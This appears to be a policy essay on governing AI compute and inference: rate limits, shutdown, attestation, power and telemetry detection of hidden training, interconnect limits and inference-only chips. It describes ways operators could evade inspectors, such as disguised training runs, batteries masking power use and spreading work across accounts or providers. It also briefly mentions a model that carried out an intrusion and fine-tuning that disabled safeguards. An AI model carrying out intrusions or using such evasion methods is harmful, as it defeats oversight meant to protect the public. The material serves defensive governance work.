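Customer identification links those totals to a person or company. The provider checks who is opening an account and issues a key that accompanies every request. The check happens once and adds no overhead to each request. Any investigation comes later and depends on the logs, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days by default for abuse monitoring and Google keeps for 60 or 90 days. Anthropic learned in August of an intrusion that one of its models had carried out in January. If a customer's agent had done the same through OpenAI's service, the default logs would have expired months before the intrusion was discovered.

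Agents also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a request. The law article *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin" identification for tying each of an AI's actions to a human principal. This is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several instances of different models. If a company resells access to a model, the provider may know only the reseller.

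A customer refused by one provider can go to another or split the work among several. Ansari's April 2026 study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. To catch a customer who used five companies, those companies would have to share their totals. The proposal works better for tracking customers who rent chips than those who buy tokens, because each chip handles a token buyer's requests along with many other people's.

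### Rate limits and shutdown

A rate limit is the fastest of these controls, because the provider's software rejects requests as soon as a customer exceeds the limit. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on its fourth tier. Rate limits most easily restrain agents that make many small requests, since every step of an agent's loop needs at least one request.

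Faster chips do not weaken a limit on requests per minute. An agent that takes a step every 12 seconds sends five requests a minute, so a limit of 4,000 supports 800 agents. If a fast chip shortens the step to 4.3 seconds, the same limit supports only about 290. The customer can run faster agents or more of them, but the maximum number of steps that reviewers have to cover each minute stays the same. However, providers set their limits for commercial reasons and raise them for customers who spend more. A regulator would have to decide how many steps are too many, and someone who wanted to exceed the limit could open more accounts.

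Shutdown is the last resort. Under Anthropic's published procedure, its safeguards team decides when to slow a customer's access, then suspend it, and finally terminate it. Once the provider cuts off an account, the agents using it get no further output and stop within about one step, although a command already running may finish. Noticing that something is wrong and deciding to act takes longer than the cutoff itself.

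Neither control helps much against someone who has the weights. Ansari cites experiments in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safeguards. A provider can still suspend an account that uses a fine-tuned model on its servers, but it has no account to suspend when the model runs on someone else's servers.

### Attestation

Attestation lets an outside verifier check which model is running. The chip isolates part of its memory and processing from the rest of the machine, measures the program and weights loaded there, and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. The verifier compares this measurement with that of an approved model. If someone has fine-tuned the model, the measurements don't match.

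The verifier can check a server when it starts and then trust it for many requests, so the check adds little overhead to small requests. A separate certificate for every output would be stronger evidence, but Ansari thinks it needs five to ten more years of research. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given output are also far from practical, because generating a proof takes far more computation than generating the output.

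Nvidia already offers the necessary isolation on its H100 and B200 chips, and Google rents out machines that can attest to what they run. As of May 2026, none of the four providers offered attestation through the services that sell access to frontier models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects that providers could comply with a mandate within two to three years. Even under a mandate, a state might obtain the manufacturer's signing keys, and an approved model can still do something harmful.

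Attestation could also support limits on training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an operator declares whether each job is training or inference when loading it onto a cluster, and security features in the hardware back up the declaration. Inspectors would still need a way to check that the operator had declared every job.

### What regulators would have to read

Recording individual queries is much more intrusive than recording training runs, because a query might concern someone's illness, divorce or legal case, while a training log concerns a company's product. Ansari compares monitoring queries to surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy law, including the EU's, permits the detail that effective enforcement would need. Google already keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models on its platform,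 including Claude Mythos, regardless of the model developer's own policy.

The objection applies to some controls more than others. A provider can enforce a rate limit or report a total without keeping any text, and attestation concerns the model rather than the text. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report only the size of a job or its hours of operation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that checks its own records and reveals only that it has complied with a set of rules. The objection still applies when a regulator wants to know what a model was used for, because that information is in the text.

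*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scheme of random checks. The operator keeps each input on site for an agreed period and sends the verifier a hash of each output, a short code that identifies the output without revealing it. Thousands of times a day, the verifier picks an output at random, and a secure machine inside the data centre repeats the calculation.

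If one output in 1,000 is false, 1,000 random checks have a 63% chance of finding a false one, and 5,000 checks have a chance of over 99%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false outputs, not on the total, so the method is practical for millions of small requests. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network cables to record the evidence, so that the operator cannot leave anything out. The system's uses would include checking that a data centre runs only approved models and that declared inference isn't training.

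### Telling training from inference

A limit on training is easier to enforce if outsiders can see what a group of chips is doing. In June 2025, the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* said that inspectors could verify, already or in the near future, how computing power is divided between training and inference. A month later, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* objected that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation.

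Ansari's April study reported that classifiers could recognise training with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguised their work. Later in 2026, three studies ran such tests.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and tried 20 families of disguise. The inspector has a physical advantage because the extra operations that training needs use energy, but an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings.

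Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. Training can be recognised by a brief dip in power use at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights and memory bandwidth limits the update. They tested four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect updated only a small set of added weights and mixed those updates into ordinary inference.

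Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to look for signs of training in the power use of a whole site. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers tracked this rhythm as it drifted, using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

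| Study | Signal | Ordinary operation | Hardest disguise | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in GPU readings | 98.2% classified correctly | 43% to 87% classified correctly | Readings the operator can't falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's cables | 97% classified correctly | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | A probe in the server |
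| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole site | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day | A meter on the site's supply |

Kimpson and colleagues allowed a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. There are 288 such periods in a day, so an honest site would set off about three alarms daily. To avoid this, they combined the evidence. For each period they calculated *p*, the chance that an honest site would score at least as high, and converted it into

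*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

At an honest site, *e* averages 1. The inspector multiplies together the values of *e* from each period and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period with *p* = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five such periods in a row would raise the alarm. This threshold kept false alarms to about one in 1,000 honest days. The operator who most often escaped detection varied how much work the chips did in each step. In a small experiment, training an equally good model this way took 93% more computation.

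These results largely answer the 2025 objection for ordinary training, provided that inspectors measure while the chips are running. They don't help distinguish harmful from harmless inference. An operator could also use batteries to hide changes in the chips' power use, unless the inspector put a meter between the batteries and the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for weaker statistical signs in timing and memory behaviour, for cases where the inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

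Specialised hardware could make it harder to tell training from inference. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of servers used only for prefill may have a regular rhythm like that of training. Nvidia and Cerebras both propose such pools, so an honest operator might trigger false alarms. Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because most of its computation can be inference. A run may therefore resemble one of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised training runs without anyone trying to hide it, though their recordings do not include reinforcement learning. The generation stage could also run on decode chips in another building, where the meter would correctly register inference.

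### Clusters that cannot train

A government could require clusters that make forbidden training impractical, instead of trying to detect it. Customers would keep their services, while developers would stop training larger models. The usual proposal is to slow the network between the chips, because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate requests.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry 100 megabytes a second. A stricter version would use devices on the cables to verify that no more than 100 kilobytes a second pass through. If racks had to exchange 200 GB at each training step, enough for 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the exchange would take half a second on the existing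 cables, 33 minutes at 100 MB a second and 23 days at 100 KB a second.

The post uses figures for Google to estimate how much bandwidth inference needs. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month, which is about 6,200 tokens a second for a rack of 100 H100 equivalents. At four bytes per token, the rack would need only about 25 KB a second.

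Faster chips have already made the stricter limit too tight. At its highest load, the Vera Rubin rack in Nexithon's comparison produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 196 KB. Agents also send new input at every step, up to 16 times as many tokens as they receive, which could raise the total to around 3 MB a second. With a limit at that level, each 200 GB exchange would still take more than 18 hours.

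Developers could respond by exchanging data less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the limit of 100 MB a second would add an average of 4 seconds to each step, which a patient developer might accept. A limit of 3 MB a second would add an average of more than two minutes. The limit therefore has to stay close to what inference needs, and a regulator would have to revise it as chips improve.

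Running prefill and decode on separate machines makes such a limit harder to set, because the KV cache has to move from one machine to the other. In some large models the cache takes up about 0.3 MB per token, so transferring it for 7,000 new tokens would mean moving about 2 GB, which would take 21 seconds at 100 MB a second. The operator would have to place both machines inside the same unrestricted group.

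The larger that group, the more training it allows. A rack of 100 H100 equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, but only a month to reach 10²³. A developer therefore could not train a frontier model from scratch in one rack but could fine-tune an existing model there.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a working prototype on AI GPUs, tested with both honest and adversarial workloads. Image and video generation needed less communication than training, so a limit on communication is less likely to block them. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, a company in this field, describes combining small groups of chips with devices that slow traffic between them. The company claims this would make training uneconomic for models at least ten times as large as today's, so a developer could perhaps still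 train one of the current size.

### Chips that cannot train

Restricting which chips are used would spare inspectors from monitoring the network. They could count the chips, confirm their type and return occasionally to check for replacements. With general-purpose chips, the size of a job is a poor guide to its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could split a large workload into smaller ones that look innocent.

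Operators might adapt inference chips for training, though this is much harder with some designs than others. Google's TPU 8i can train models. A Groq 3 LPX rack has room to train only a small model, and training a larger one by joining many racks would take new software and a great deal of hardware. But Nvidia sells LPX for use alongside Vera Rubin GPUs, which can train models. A data centre with only LPX racks would pass inspection more easily but handle long inputs less well. If it used the recommended mix, it would still need a limit on its GPUs.

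Chips with the model built into their circuits, such as those made by Taalas, would give stronger assurance. An inspector who had tested one would know which model it ran and that the chip could not train that model. Nobody could load a banned model onto the chip, and regulators could examine a new model during the two months Taalas needs to make a chip for it. The inspector would still have to confirm that the circuits matched the approved weights, for instance by comparing the chip's answers with those of a reference copy.

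This permanence is also a risk, because if researchers found a dangerous flaw after delivery, the manufacturer could not update the weights, and somebody would have to switch off or remove the chips. The small adjustments that Taalas lets customers make might also weaken a model's safeguards. Any of these chips can also generate text for training other models elsewhere. So far Taalas has demonstrated the idea only with a small model from 2024.

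### Open-weight models on private hardware

Most of these controls depend on someone other than the user running the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider counts the tokens, knows the customer or can cut off access. They could keep a log but would not have to show it to anyone.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A control that works only through the providers of closed models may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year.

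The hardware requirements limit who can use these models privately. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which argues for running models on local devices, puts the limit for a single device at about 70 billion weights after compression. At half a byte per weight, such a model takes up 35 GB, so it would fit on one 80 GB H100 but not on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. Gemma 4 31B, at about 16 GB, would fit on the consumer card. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 336 GB before counting the KV cache, or two B200s, which a small company could afford but few households could.

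The three-month gap therefore applies to people with access to servers. Models that fit on a home computer are smaller and probably further behind. Many users of the largest open-weight models will rent chips, so customer checks can still cover them, though the cloud company may see only that they have rented two GPUs.

For privately owned chips, Ansari resorts to hardware controls. One design in the April study would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop part of the chip from working when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. The blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each and take up about half a percent of an H100. Development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use. If chipmakers started now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. It would not affect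 chips that people already own.

### Dependence on large providers

Usage accounting, customer identification, rate limits and shutdown depend on the companies that serve models. Ansari judges that ten of the twenty controls would be main tools for a cloud platform, seven for a national government and five for an international agreement. The platform can act on every request that passes through it, while a government usually has to act through the platform. Attestation depends more on the chipmaker, whose keys sign the measurements. Power meters and network limits don't require either company's cooperation, but inspectors need access to the site, which a hostile state would refuse.

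A large model can fill several racks of Groq's or Cerebras's chips, so the fastest inference will probably remain in large data centres with few owners. These designs also add some new companies that a regulator has to cover, since Cerebras now serves models to customers itself. But if manufacturers put chips with built-in weights into ordinary computers or robots, a capable model could run very fast with no provider involved.

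At the end of 2026, the stronger effect is that fast inference is concentrated among large providers. An agent that runs a frontier model at 750 tokens a second almost certainly uses a large provider's hardware, and the provider can stop it by limiting its rate or suspending its account. An agent on a private GPU is slower, which leaves more time to review its actions, but its owner may be the only person who knows it exists.
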